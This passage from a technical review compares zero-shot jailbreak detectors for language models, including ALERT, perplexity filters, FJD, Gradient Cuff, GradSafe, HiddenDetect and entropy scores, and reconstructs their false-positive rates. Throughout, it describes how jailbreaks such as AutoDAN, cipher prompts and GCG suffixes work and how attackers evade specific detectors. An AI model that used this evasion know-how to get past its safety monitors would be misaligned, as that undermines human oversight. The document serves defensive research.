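KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ (d/N) Σᵢ log(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + log(M/(N − 1))

Here d is the number of dimensions, and N and M are the numbers of prompts in the two classes. For each prompt i in the first class, ρᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own class, and νᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the other class. The logarithm is near 0 when the classes overlap, because the two distances are similar, and larger when each class forms its own cluster, because νᵢ is then larger than ρᵢ. The factor d inflates the result. Llama 3 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so νᵢ values just 10% larger than ρᵢ add up to about 390. The absolute values mean little, but they can be compared across layers because all the layers have the same width.

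The divergence rose with depth, peaked at the third and fourth layers, and then fell. Lin and colleagues chose the fourth layer for all three models they tested. Classifying a prompt at that layer also saves computation, because the operator can stop the model before it runs the remaining layers.

A zero-shot detector needs benign prompts to lie far from plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts to lie close to them, so large gaps between all the classes are not ideal.

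### ALERT: gating and context features

The second step looks for features with both properties. Each layer of a modern language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. In the models tested here, the block computes two vectors from its input x and multiplies them channel by channel (a channel is one position in the vector):

h = c ⊙ g, with c = Lin_c(x) and g = σ(Lin_g(x))

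Lin_c and Lin_g are linear maps, and σ is an activation function. Another linear map turns h into the block's output, which feeds into the hidden state. Lin and colleagues call c the context features and g the gating features. They suspected that the multiplication weakens signals that c and g carry separately.

To check, they gave each channel i a relative-difference score against plain harmful requests:

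RD(i, p) = |mean of channel i over class p − mean over plain harmful requests| / standard deviation over plain harmful requests

The class p is either benign (B) or jailbreak (J). Suppose a channel averages 2.0 on plain harmful requests with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.0 on benign prompts and 1.8 on jailbreak prompts. Then RD(i, B) is 2 and RD(i, J) is 0.4. A classifier that used this channel to tell plain harmful requests from benign prompts would also flag most of the jailbreak prompts, without having trained on any.

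With Llama 3 8B and AdvBench, Lin and colleagues picked the 200 channels with the largest RD(i, B) − RD(i, J). For gating and context features, RD(i, J) stayed below 1 on these channels, while RD(i, B) was often above 1. For hidden states, both scores stayed below 1 and many were near 0. The comparison somewhat favours gating and context features, because a layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 channels for each of them but only 4,096 for hidden states, so their best 200 come from a larger pool. A channel-by-channel comparison also doesn't measure how well a classifier could do by combining many weak channels.

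Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker signal in hidden states to the useful channels in c and g rarely coinciding. The overlap between the top 10% of channels in each vector would be 10% of all channels if they were the same ones, but only 1% (10% of 10%) if they were unrelated. At every cutoff, the measured overlap was close to what unrelated channels would give. A channel that responds strongly in one vector is therefore usually multiplied by a value that carries no such signal. They suggest that this loss builds up over the layers, which would explain why the classes differ most in early ones, but they did not alter a model to test the idea.

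### ALERT: weighting the tokens

So far every token counts equally, and a long template can swamp a short request. If the template has 190 tokens and the payload 10, the payload makes up 5% of the average. ALERT's third step gives less weight to unusual tokens. It computes two prototypes from the training data, v_B for benign prompts and v_H for plain harmful requests, each the average feature vector of its class. A token with features tᵢ then gets the weight

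αᵢ(p) = exp(−‖tᵢ − v_p‖) / Σⱼ exp(−‖tⱼ − v_p‖), for p = B or H

and the prompt's features are

x̄ = Σᵢ ½ [αᵢ(B) + αᵢ(H)] tᵢ

ALERT does this separately for gating features and context features. In a prompt of three tokens at distances 1, 1 and 3 from both prototypes, the weights are 47%, 47% and 6%, instead of a third each. The formula has no scaling factor, so how sharply it discounts a token depends on the typical distances in a given model. A token 5 units farther away than another gets less than 1% of the other's weight.

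A token scores well if it is close to either prototype, so this step favours ordinary tokens, whether or not they are harmful. To justify the step, Lin and colleagues split jailbreak prompts by hand into template and request, and found that the templates' features lay farther from both prototypes than the requests' did. That makes sense for templates full of odd characters. But the letters to the retired detective consist of ordinary words, and there is no obvious reason why the formula would discount them. If an attack garbles the request and leaves the text around it in plain English, the formula may even discount the request.

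### Two classifiers, one verdict

ALERT trains one classifier on the gating features and another on the context features. Both are variational information bottlenecks, neural networks that compress their input into a noisy code z and predict the label from z alone. In the standard form, training minimises

prediction error + β × KL(q(z | x̄) ‖ r(z))

where q(z | x̄) is the distribution of codes for this prompt and r(z) is a reference distribution that is the same for every prompt. The second term penalises the network for keeping information about the prompt, and β sets the size of the penalty. The network should then keep only what helps it predict the label.

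Lin and colleagues chose this bottleneck design to avoid overfitting to shallow correlations, but a bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the label, including any shortcut in the training data. The benign prompts probably do more to prevent shortcuts, because they are rewrites of the harmful requests. Sentence structure therefore does not predict the label, whereas it could for the probes that Wang and colleagues trained, though a classifier could still learn to recognise dangerous words.

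ALERT averages the two classifiers' outputs and picks the more probable label. If the gating classifier gives a 40% probability of harm and the context classifier 90%, the average is 65% and ALERT flags the prompt. This rule needs no jailbreak prompts to set a threshold, so in that respect it meets the strict definition of zero-shot. However, it gives the operator no control over the false-positive rate. Lin and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the TPR at a fixed FPR. They set the network sizes and β by automatic search, but don't say which prompts they used to compare settings. The choice of prompts probably mattered little, because the scores barely changed when they varied the settings.

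### What ALERT scored

Lin and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench, XSTest and StrongREJECT. They disguised them with two optimisation-based methods, AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack, and with CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task. The protected models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. For most combinations of attack, model and dataset, the disguised requests got past the model's own refusals more than 90% of the time.

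The rivals were JBShield, Self-Examination and three other methods: GradSafe uses gradients, Gradient Cuff measures how the model's refusals react to small changes, and FJD uses the probabilities of the model's output after an added instruction. Average accuracy over the nine combinations of dataset and attack was as follows:

| Detector | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
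| ALERT | 96.3% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| FJD | 75.8% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Gradient Cuff | 74.2% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| GradSafe | 59.1% | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| Self-Examination | 51.8% | 51.6% | 52.3% |
| JBShield | 50.4% | 51.2% | 48.8% |

ALERT's lead is large, but some of the comparisons are odd. On Mistral 7B, Gradient Cuff did far worse than guessing. Its accuracy on StrongREJECT was 6.35% for two of the attacks, with an F1 of 0, so it flagged most of the benign prompts and none of the jailbreak prompts. Reversing its verdicts would have given 94% accuracy. Its score clearly carried information on this model, but the set-up interpreted it in the wrong direction, so ALERT's margin there is little evidence of which signal is better.

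The averages also hide ALERT's own weak spots. With Vicuna 7B and AutoDAN on XSTest, its accuracy was 68%.

### Which step does the work

Lin and colleagues also tested simpler versions of ALERT on Llama 3 8B with AdvBench. They published accuracy and F1, and because the test had only 104 attacks and 104 benign prompts, one can work back to the counts:

| Features | AutoDAN caught | Adaptive Attack caught | CodeChameleon caught | Benign prompts flagged |
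| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states, layer 1 | 0 | 15 | 56 | 3 |
| Hidden states, layer 4 | 0 | 33 | 93 | 2 |
| Gating and context features, layer 4 | 93 | 102 | 103 | 2 |
| The same with token weights (full ALERT) | 101 | 104 | 104 | 2 |

In each row, the number of flagged benign prompts comes out the same for all three attacks. This supports the reconstruction, because the numbers should match if the benign prompts were the same.

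Replacing hidden states with gating and context features raises accuracy on AutoDAN from 49% to 94%, and the token weights bring it to 98%. Changing the layer helps against the other two attacks but not against AutoDAN. Lin and colleagues did not try gating and context features from other layers, so the ablation does not show whether the fourth layer matters to the final detector.

### How many benign prompts does ALERT flag?

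The same arithmetic works for the main test, XSTest with Llama 3 8B, where ALERT had an accuracy of 96.20% and an F1 of 96.38% for every attack. JBShield caught no attacks and had an accuracy of 49.37%, or 39/79, so the test had 40 attack prompts and 39 benign ones. ALERT's accuracy is 76/79, so it made three errors. If all three were false alarms, its F1 would be 80/83, or 96.39%. With one missed attack and two false alarms, it would be 78/81, or 96.30%. The first case is closest to the reported F1, so ALERT caught all 40 attack prompts and flagged 3 of the 39 benign ones, an FPR of 7.7%. With so few benign prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 20%.

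Applying the method to all the published scores gives these counts, with small rounding differences in places:

| Model | AdvBench, benign flagged (of 104) | XSTest, benign flagged (of 39) | StrongREJECT, benign flagged (of 64) | Overall FPR | AutoDAN prompts missed (of 208) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5.8% | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 1 | 7 | 8.2% | 26 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4 | 11 | 7 | 10.6% | 28 |

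(For StrongREJECT, ALERT's scores fit a test of 128 prompts and the rivals' scores fit 126, so the test sets may have differed slightly.)

ALERT missed almost none of the Adaptive Attack and CodeChameleon prompts, so outside AutoDAN most of its errors are false alarms. At an FPR of 5.8%, it would wrongly flag 5,800 of every 100,000 benign prompts, which is a lot for a public service. Everyday prompts might set off fewer false alarms, because the benign prompts in this test were unusually hard. They imitate harmful requests, and some touch on sensitive subjects, such as a security audit of a network. Lin and colleagues had a second language model check them and reviewed by hand the ones it rejected as not benign, which made up 3% to 9% depending on the dataset.

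### Attacks in the design

ALERT's classifiers and prototypes come only from benign prompts and plain harmful requests, but jailbreak prompts informed its design. Lin and colleagues chose the layer after comparing AutoDAN prompts with the other classes, chose the features after measuring where jailbreak prompts fell, and added the token weights after breaking jailbreak prompts into their parts. The test reused the datasets from this analysis, and AutoDAN was also one of the three test attacks.

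The choice of layer probably gave ALERT little unfair advantage. The analysis used Llama 3 8B, but the same layer also worked for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. ALERT also did better on the other two attacks than on AutoDAN.

The choice of features is a more serious problem. The detector caught no AutoDAN prompts when it used hidden states, but caught most of them when it used gating and context features. A developer without any jailbreak prompts would have had to choose between the two by how well they separated plain harmful requests from benign prompts. Hidden states usually do that well on data from a single source, so both options might have looked equally good. Measuring how well ALERT detects attacks that played no part in its design would require freezing the design and testing it on attacks published afterwards.

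### Harm or odd form?

None of the benign test prompts had a template, so ALERT might have detected the unusual format of jailbreak prompts instead of harm. Across the three models, it missed 58 of 624 AutoDAN prompts, which are written in readable text, but only 1 of 624 CodeChameleon prompts, in which the request is encrypted. One would expect the opposite if ALERT recognised the harmful request itself.

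The model can hardly have decoded an encrypted request by the fourth layer. Even the first layer's hidden states were enough to catch 56 of the 104 CodeChameleon prompts in the ablation, which suggests that the classifier relies on a much simpler cue. The cue could be a word such as "bomb", which stays readable if a cipher only shuffles the words of a request but not if it replaces letters. Lin and colleagues don't specify which ciphers they used. The cue could also be the prompt's form, since a prompt full of program code looks unlike anything in the training data and a classifier with only two labels has to give it one of them.

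The odd form of jailbreak prompts doesn't by itself explain why ALERT would label them harmful, since nothing in its training links strangeness to harm. In the ablation, the hidden-state classifier labelled every AutoDAN prompt benign. ALERT labelled most jailbreak prompts harmful with three models and three attacks, which is unlikely to be luck and supports the premise. But templates can share other features with harmful requests. Many mention breaking rules or ignoring ethics, and a classifier that has learned to link such words to harm would flag a template whatever request it contained. Testing ALERT on benign requests in the same templates would show which explanation is right.

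### The same training with other detectors

ALERT doesn't seem to have been independently replicated yet. A later paper, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026), also uses harmful and benign prototypes, but its method classifies a prompt directly by which prototype is closer. The method first fine-tunes the model that produces the representations to move the two classes further apart, which raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points on four benchmarks. But Qiu and Li adapt the method to each benchmark separately, so their results don't show how well it would transfer from plain requests to unseen attacks.

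Tehabsim and colleagues come closer to the same setting. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from 800 benign prompts and 800 plain harmful requests, and chose its layer by cross-validation on those same prompts, so attacks played no part in that choice. They then set the threshold on prompts from real users and tested the probe on twelve attack families:

| Model | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at a 5% FPR target | Mean TPR at a 1% FPR target |
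| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

These figures are far below ALERT's, but better features may not be the only reason, because the benign prompts also differed. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the 5% threshold on Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions, the same probe caught 88% of the attacks on Llama 3 8B. At that threshold, it also flagged 12% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. On Llama-2 7B, it caught 95% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the ToxicChat prompts. ALERT's benign prompts covered sensitive subjects but were also tidy instructions, so its false-positive rate might also rise on real traffic.

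The averages also hide cases where the probe failed completely. At the 5% target, it caught none of the prompts from the suffix attack SAA on Llama 3 8B, but 47% of them on Mistral 7B.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK, the detector that compares each prompt with benign and plain harmful reference prompts. They used their set of 850 different requests in SAA's format, with and without the suffix. At the 5% target on Llama 3 8B, MTK caught 97% of the prompts without the suffix and 0.7% with it. On Llama-2 7B, the suffix cut detection from 94% to 11%. The requests were the same in both versions, so the suffix alone caused these drops. On Mistral 7B, MTK caught more than 99% of the prompts either way.

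## What signals does the protected model give without training on attacks?

ALERT and the probes above all train a classifier on labelled prompts. Other detectors work without training a classifier. They compute a single number from the protected model, such as its confidence in the first word of its answer, and flag the prompt if that number crosses a threshold. Each score relies on an assumption about how jailbreak prompts affect a model, so one can usually work out which attacks it is likely to miss. Some developers used jailbreak prompts to tune a setting, so their methods aren't strictly zero-shot.

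### Perplexity of the prompt

A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how improbable a text is:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas, and separately Jain and colleagues, proposed rejecting prompts with a high perplexity. The method was suited to detecting GCG attacks, which add suffixes of odd characters that no ordinary user would write. If a request has ten tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, its perplexity is 10. If GCG adds ten tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each, the perplexity rises to 316. The check takes one pass over the prompt, and benign prompts are enough to set the threshold.

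Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a strange suffix. If the same ten odd tokens follow 190 ordinary ones, the perplexity is only 14. A fluent attack has no odd tokens to detect. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* tested perplexity on Llama-2 7B against handwritten jailbreaks that set the model's instruction following against its safety training. The AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

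The same paper found an even lower value, 0.007, for Cipher, an attack that teaches the model a cipher through a fixed set of instructions and examples. Nearly all the attack prompts were more predictable than nearly all the benign ones. A filter for unusually low perplexity would have caught the attack prompts, but a developer who had never seen Cipher would have had little reason to build one.

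Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, tested a perplexity filter against six kinds of attack, including GCG, AutoDAN and translation into other languages. On average, it caught 73% of attacks on Llama-2 7B and 40% on Vicuna 7B. It did best against GCG, even when they modified GCG to evade their own detector, Gradient Cuff. A perplexity filter is therefore still useful for catching random-looking suffixes with little compute, but it can't serve as the only detector.

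### Confidence in the first word of the answer

Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) uses the model's output instead of the prompt's text. It assumes that the model's most likely first word has a lower probability after a jailbreak prompt than after a benign one. The jailbreak pushes the model towards an answer while its safety training pushes it towards a refusal, so no single first word gets most of the probability.

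FJD puts a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", in front of the prompt and computes

P(x) = max over v of softmax(z(a ⊕ x)/τ)ᵥ

Here a is the instruction, z contains the model's raw scores (logits) for every possible first token v, and τ is a temperature. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. FJD flags the prompt if P, the probability of the most likely token, is below the threshold.

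A temperature above 1 evens out the token probabilities, which can change how two prompts rank by confidence. In an example from the paper, the model assigns three tokens logits of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence in its top token is 73% for the first prompt and 79% for the second. At a temperature of 2, it is 62% and 58%. Confidence falls more for the second prompt because both of the other tokens have fairly high logits. The paper suggests that jailbreak prompts tend to produce logits like those of the second prompt.

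The instruction turned out to matter more than the temperature. The table shows AUROC with and without it, using temperature scaling in both cases:

| Attack | Protected model | Confidence without the instruction | Full FJD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Cipher | Llama-2 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cipher | Vicuna 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
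| Handwritten, competing objectives | Llama-2 7B | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten, competing objectives | Vicuna 7B | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Without the instruction, AutoDAN prompts made Vicuna more confident than benign prompts did, the opposite of the pattern FJD relies on. A successful AutoDAN search can make the first word of a compliant answer very likely, which may explain this result. According to the paper, the instruction helps because it influences the answer to a benign prompt more than the answer to a jailbreak, where the template takes up most of the model's attention. An analysis of Vicuna 7B supports this explanation, since the instruction contributed more to the first token when the prompt was benign.

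FJD adds very little time, because the model has to compute the first token's probabilities anyway. On Llama-2, it raised the time for a set of benign prompts from 394 to 396 seconds, while a perplexity check raised it to 412. The instruction stays in the prompt, so it can slightly change the answers that ordinary users get.

An attack that gives the model's first word a very high probability should get past FJD. The paper tested this by optimising suffixes with the detector in place, which lowered the AUROC on Vicuna 7B to 0.48. With suffixes optimised on Llama-2 or Guanaco, another open model, the AUROC on Vicuna stayed at about 0.9. An attacker therefore seems to need access to the protected model or a close copy.

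FJD uses low confidence in the first word of the model's response as a sign of a jailbreak, but harmless prompts can cause low confidence too. For example, a response to a request for a poem could reasonably start with many different words. The benign test prompts were conversations, reasoning problems and language exercises, so the results don't show how often FJD would flag a harmless request inside a jailbreak template.

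*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* uses more of the same information. For each of the first five output tokens, it takes the 50 highest logits and computes

hᵢ = −log softmax(lᵢ), for the 50 likeliest tokens at position i

This gives 250 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then learns to separate attacks from benign prompts. The paper also reports that attacks usually increase the entropy of the first token, meaning the probability is spread over more candidates. This finding fits FJD's assumption.

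Unlike FJD, this detector learns from data which patterns are suspicious, so it could adapt to a case like AutoDAN on Vicuna. But it isn't zero-shot, because it needs jailbreak prompts for training. Its training set for Llama-2 7B contained 100 GCG and 100 AutoDAN prompts, and the one for GPT-4 contained only 15 attacks.

### Refusals under small changes

A chat model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a malicious prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Gradient Cuff, the detector that Hu and colleagues built, uses this variation. It first generates N answers to the prompt and searches them for refusal phrases such as "Sorry". The share of answers without a refusal is

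f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals)/N

If f is below 0.5, the model refuses more often than not and Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it measures how sharply f changes when the prompt changes slightly. Words can't change by a tiny amount, so the method adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token (the vector that represents the token when it enters the model). It does this P times and estimates a gradient:

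g(x) = Σᵢ [f(x ⊕ μuᵢ) − f(x)]/μ × uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random vector, and μ sets the size of the change. Gradient Cuff flags the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues found that such changes affect refusals more strongly when a prompt is malicious.

As an invented example, take the letters to the retired detective, which try to get the crime-novel chatbot to name the murderer. Out of ten answers, three are refusals and seven name the murderer, so f is 0.7 and the prompt passes the first step. The detector then tries three random changes, with μ set to 0.02:

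| Version of the prompt | Refusals out of 10 | f | Change in f | Change divided by μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3 | 0.7 | | |
| First change | 6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −15 |
| Second change | 1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +10 |
| Third change | 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −5 |

If the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, each random vector has a length of about 64, and any two of them are almost perpendicular. The length of g is therefore about 64 × √(15² + 10² + 5²), or 1,200. If the threshold is 500, the detector flags the letters. When a reader asks when the novel came out, no version gets a refusal, so the score is 0. If one changed version happened to cause a single refusal, the score would be 320, still below the threshold.

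Some of the score is due to chance, because each refusal rate f is estimated from only ten answers. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 30% would often show changes in f of about 0.2 even if the random vectors had no effect. The second step may therefore work partly by catching prompts that the model sometimes refuses, whether or not small changes strongly affect those refusals. That is still useful, because models rarely refuse ordinary requests. It also suggests that the method will miss attacks that the model answers every time, before and after the changes, because their score is 0.

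Gradient Cuff sets its threshold on benign prompts alone, so that it rejects no more than a chosen share of them. Hu and colleagues took these from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat models, after removing toxic prompts. They then tested the method on 100 other benign prompts and on 100 AdvBench requests disguised by each of six attacks. The table gives the average TPR, with the FPR in brackets:

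| Protected model | First step only | Both steps, 1% FPR target | Both steps, 5% FPR target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 69.8% (1.2%) | 79.7% (1.2%) | 88.3% (2.2%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 29.6% (0.8%) | 53.6% (1.0%) | 74.3% (3.4%) |

The second step helps most on Vicuna, which is easier to jailbreak. These rates count every refusal as a detection, including those the model would have made without a detector, which for Vicuna was about 23% of the attacks. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR to evade Gradient Cuff, the true positive rate for that attack fell from 69% to 36% on Vicuna but stayed at about 77% on Llama-2.

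The main drawback is the amount of computation. With N and P both set to 10, a prompt that passes the first step requires 110 generated answers. Running them in parallel saves time, and in one reported measurement ten times as many queries took only 1.3 times as long. But it doesn't remove the extra computation, and every benign prompt that passes the first step goes through the full procedure.

### Gradients towards a compliant answer

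GradSafe uses a different kind of gradient. It pairs the prompt with the answer "Sure" and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Xie and colleagues reasoned that for an unsafe prompt, this change would have to undo the model's safety training, so different unsafe prompts should have gradients that point in similar directions on some parameters.

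To find these parameters, Xie and colleagues split Llama-2 7B's gradient matrices into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column. For each slice, they averaged the gradients of two unsafe example prompts to get a reference. They then computed the cosine similarity between this reference and the gradient of each of their four examples, two unsafe and two safe. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They kept the roughly 200,000 slices where the average similarity of the unsafe examples exceeded that of the safe examples by more than 1. Since similarity can't be greater than 1, the safe examples must have had a negative average on these slices.

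The score of a new prompt is its average similarity to the references on the chosen slices:

s(x) = (1/|S|) Σₖ cos(gₖ(x), rₖ), for k in S

GradSafe-Zero flags the prompt if s is above 0.25. On ToxicChat, Xie and colleagues got an AUPRC of 0.755 with the chosen slices and 0.633 when they compared the whole gradient at once.

With only two unsafe examples, each example's gradient is partly similar to the average because it makes up half of it. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average. The filter can therefore select slices where the two examples have little in common, as long as the safe examples' gradients point the other way. More unsafe examples should reduce this effect. When Xie and colleagues drew the unsafe examples at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with two examples and 0.928 with five, and the results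 varied about half as much with five.

Two other tests support the link to safety training. On XSTest, replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered GradSafe's AUPRC only from 0.936 to 0.914, whereas replacing it with the neutral word "I" lowered it to 0.687. GradSafe scored 0.574 with the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, compared with about 0.44 for a random ranking.

GradSafe should therefore do badly when the protected model has weak safety training, or when an attack uses a format that the training didn't cover. The FJD paper's comparison fits both predictions. Across four groups of attacks, GradSafe's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on Llama-2 7B and from 0.71 to 0.79 on Vicuna 7B. Cipher was the hardest group to detect on both models.

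Each check takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, and the backward pass needs extra memory. In the FJD paper's tests, the checks added 11 seconds to the 394 seconds Llama-2 needed for the benign prompts.

### Refusal signals between the layers

A model may start to form a refusal in its middle layers and still answer. HiddenDetect looks for such signs by comparing hidden states with refusal words. One way to do this is to multiply the hidden state h at layer ℓ by the model's unembedding matrix W, which normally turns the last layer's hidden state into logits for the next token. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens. The similarity to refusal words is then

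sₗ(x) = cos(W hₗ, r)

where r has a 1 for each word on a list such as "sorry" and "cannot" and a 0 for every other word. This costs little, because the model computes the hidden states anyway. But the score can only catch an attack if the prompt still brings refusal words to the surface somewhere in the model.

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues criticise HiddenDetect because they think a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while leaving other signs of harm intact. To follow these signs through a model, they trained a probe at each layer on the last token's hidden state. On Qwen3 4B, the probes could separate harmful and benign prompts from the first layer onwards.

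Liu and colleagues then added prefixes, suffixes and role-play to harmful prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, probes on the early layers still detected most prompts with an added prefix, but probes on the later layers missed many. Suffixes hurt detection most in the middle layers. Role-play and similar changes reduced the models' refusals by 41% but lowered the middle-layer probes' performance by only 6%. Like the earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, this suggests that a jailbreak often stops the model from acting on a sign of harm without erasing that sign.

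Liu and colleagues also compared the hidden states of each harmful prompt with those of its altered version. On Qwen2.5 7B, similarity stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 through the early and middle layers for most kinds of change. For role-play and similar changes, it dropped below 0.6 in the last few layers, and they concluded that the model overrides its refusal there. But the last layers prepare the next word, so two prompts that get different answers have to differ there. The drop may simply result from the changed answer.

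The harmful training prompts were sexual image descriptions, and the benign ones described scenes at home. A probe trained on these could have learned to recognise sexual content, or anything that doesn't resemble a home scene. Even so, Sentinel, a detector that combined several layers, flagged 91% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts about other subjects. HiddenDetect and GradSafe each flagged about 67%. Liu and colleagues report these figures as accuracies, but the test set contains only attacks, so the figures don't show how many benign prompts the detectors would flag.

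Results on other data are mixed. Sentinel separated harmful from benign multi-turn conversations with 97% accuracy. On a set of labelled tweets and other texts, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the protected model. GradSafe's accuracy on that set was only 32%, perhaps again because its threshold was carried over from Llama-2.

In the study, using more than one layer made the detector harder to evade. An attacker who knew the detector could evade a single-layer probe every time, after about 13 optimisation steps on average. The same kind of attack succeeded at most 58% of the time against the combined layers.

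### Entropy in the middle layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also use the logit lens, but they measure how uncertain the model is instead of looking for particular words. At a chosen layer ℓ, they convert each token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token and compute the entropy:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₗ(v | x₁, …, xₜ) log pₗ(v | x₁, …, xₜ)

The entropy of the model's next-token prediction is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Measuring it at each token of the prompt gives a series of values, and the score depends on how they rise and fall. The best score, monotonicity, is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen. If the entropy at five tokens is 5.1, 4.8, 4.9, 4.2 and 3.9, three of the four steps go down, so the monotonicity is 0.75. Computing the score requires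 one additional projection per token but no extra pass through the model.

Mean AUROC over six pairs of harmful and benign datasets, measured about two thirds of the way through the model, was 0.941 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 for Gemma 7B. These results are about plain harmful requests, although Nikolenko and colleagues describe them as a signal of jailbreaks. The team took its harmful prompts straight from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and doesn't mention applying any attack to them. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, and the team leaves tests on safety-trained models to future work.

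The score also failed when the benign prompts resembled the harmful ones. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. With these as the benign set, mean AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, but complete overlap would only lower the AUROC to 0.5, so something other than harm must be driving the score. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.09 when the harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT, which means that the benign prompt got the more suspicious score in about 91% of pairs.

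Prompt length and sentence form could plausibly explain the results. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy but have yet to compare their score with simple measures of length or vocabulary. Their layer-by-layer results also weaken the case for the middle layers. On Llama, monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, and this barely changed until near the final layer. The average entropy at the last layer, a much simpler measure, reached 0.912. The method is better seen as an early finding about base models than as a jailbreak detector.

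### Asking the model for a verdict

In self-examination, the operator prompts the protected model itself to act as the judge. A one-word verdict on the user's prompt takes little compute. Other versions have the model judge its own answer, so it has to generate that answer first.

There is usually no formula or threshold, since the verdict is just a word:

flag x if the model's reply to "Is this prompt safe? x" contains "unsafe"

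An operator could get a score from the probability of the word "unsafe" and use benign prompts to set a threshold. Without a threshold, the operator can't directly control the false-positive rate, and some models often label harmless prompts "unsafe". When Xie and colleagues asked models to classify ToxicChat prompts, Llama-2 7B caught 82% of the unsafe ones, but three quarters of the prompts it flagged were harmless. GPT-4 caught 83%, and about half of its flags were wrong.

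Repeating the question can cause more false alarms. Erase-Check, another method that Hu and colleagues tested, tries to expose a harmful request by cutting away the suffix that hides it. It removes parts of the prompt, asks the model about the original and each remaining version, and rejects the prompt if any verdict is "unsafe". If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm, a check with 21 verdicts would reject 66% of benign prompts. In the test, Erase-Check caught most attacks but also rejected almost all benign prompts.

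Self-examination can also miss harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues asked several models to judge prompts from I2P, a collection of unsafe prompts for image generators. The Llama models recognised about three quarters of them as unsafe, but four Qwen models recognised only 28% to 40%. A model may also follow the jailbreak's instructions instead of judging them, or fail to decode a cipher when it replies in one word. The method should therefore work best on harmful requests that are easy to read.

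### Where jailbreak samples come in

The methods differ in whether they use jailbreak prompts, and at which step:

| Method | Extra work per prompt | How developers set it up | Use of jailbreak prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | One pass over the prompt | Threshold from benign prompts | None |
| Gradient Cuff | Up to 110 generated answers | Threshold from benign prompts | None |
| Self-examination | One short answer | Written question, no threshold | None |
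| Middle-layer entropy | One projection per token | Direction from held-out prompts, no threshold | None |
| GradSafe | A forward and a backward pass | Four example prompts, threshold of 0.25 | One of the four examples |
| FJD | Almost none | Temperature tuned on training data | Tuning the temperature |
| Single-pass detection | The first five output tokens | Trained classifier | Training |

HiddenDetect's basic idea needs only a list of refusal words, and its threshold could be set using benign prompts. A second version of FJD learns its instruction from GCG and AutoDAN attack prompts, so it belongs with single-pass detection.

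FJD could probably do without jailbreak prompts and detect attacks almost as well. On three 7B models, removing the temperature step but keeping the instruction lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05 against AutoDAN and Cipher. An operator could then set the threshold on benign prompts, as Gradient Cuff does. GradSafe could replace its templated example with a plain harmful request, but the effect on jailbreak detection is unknown.

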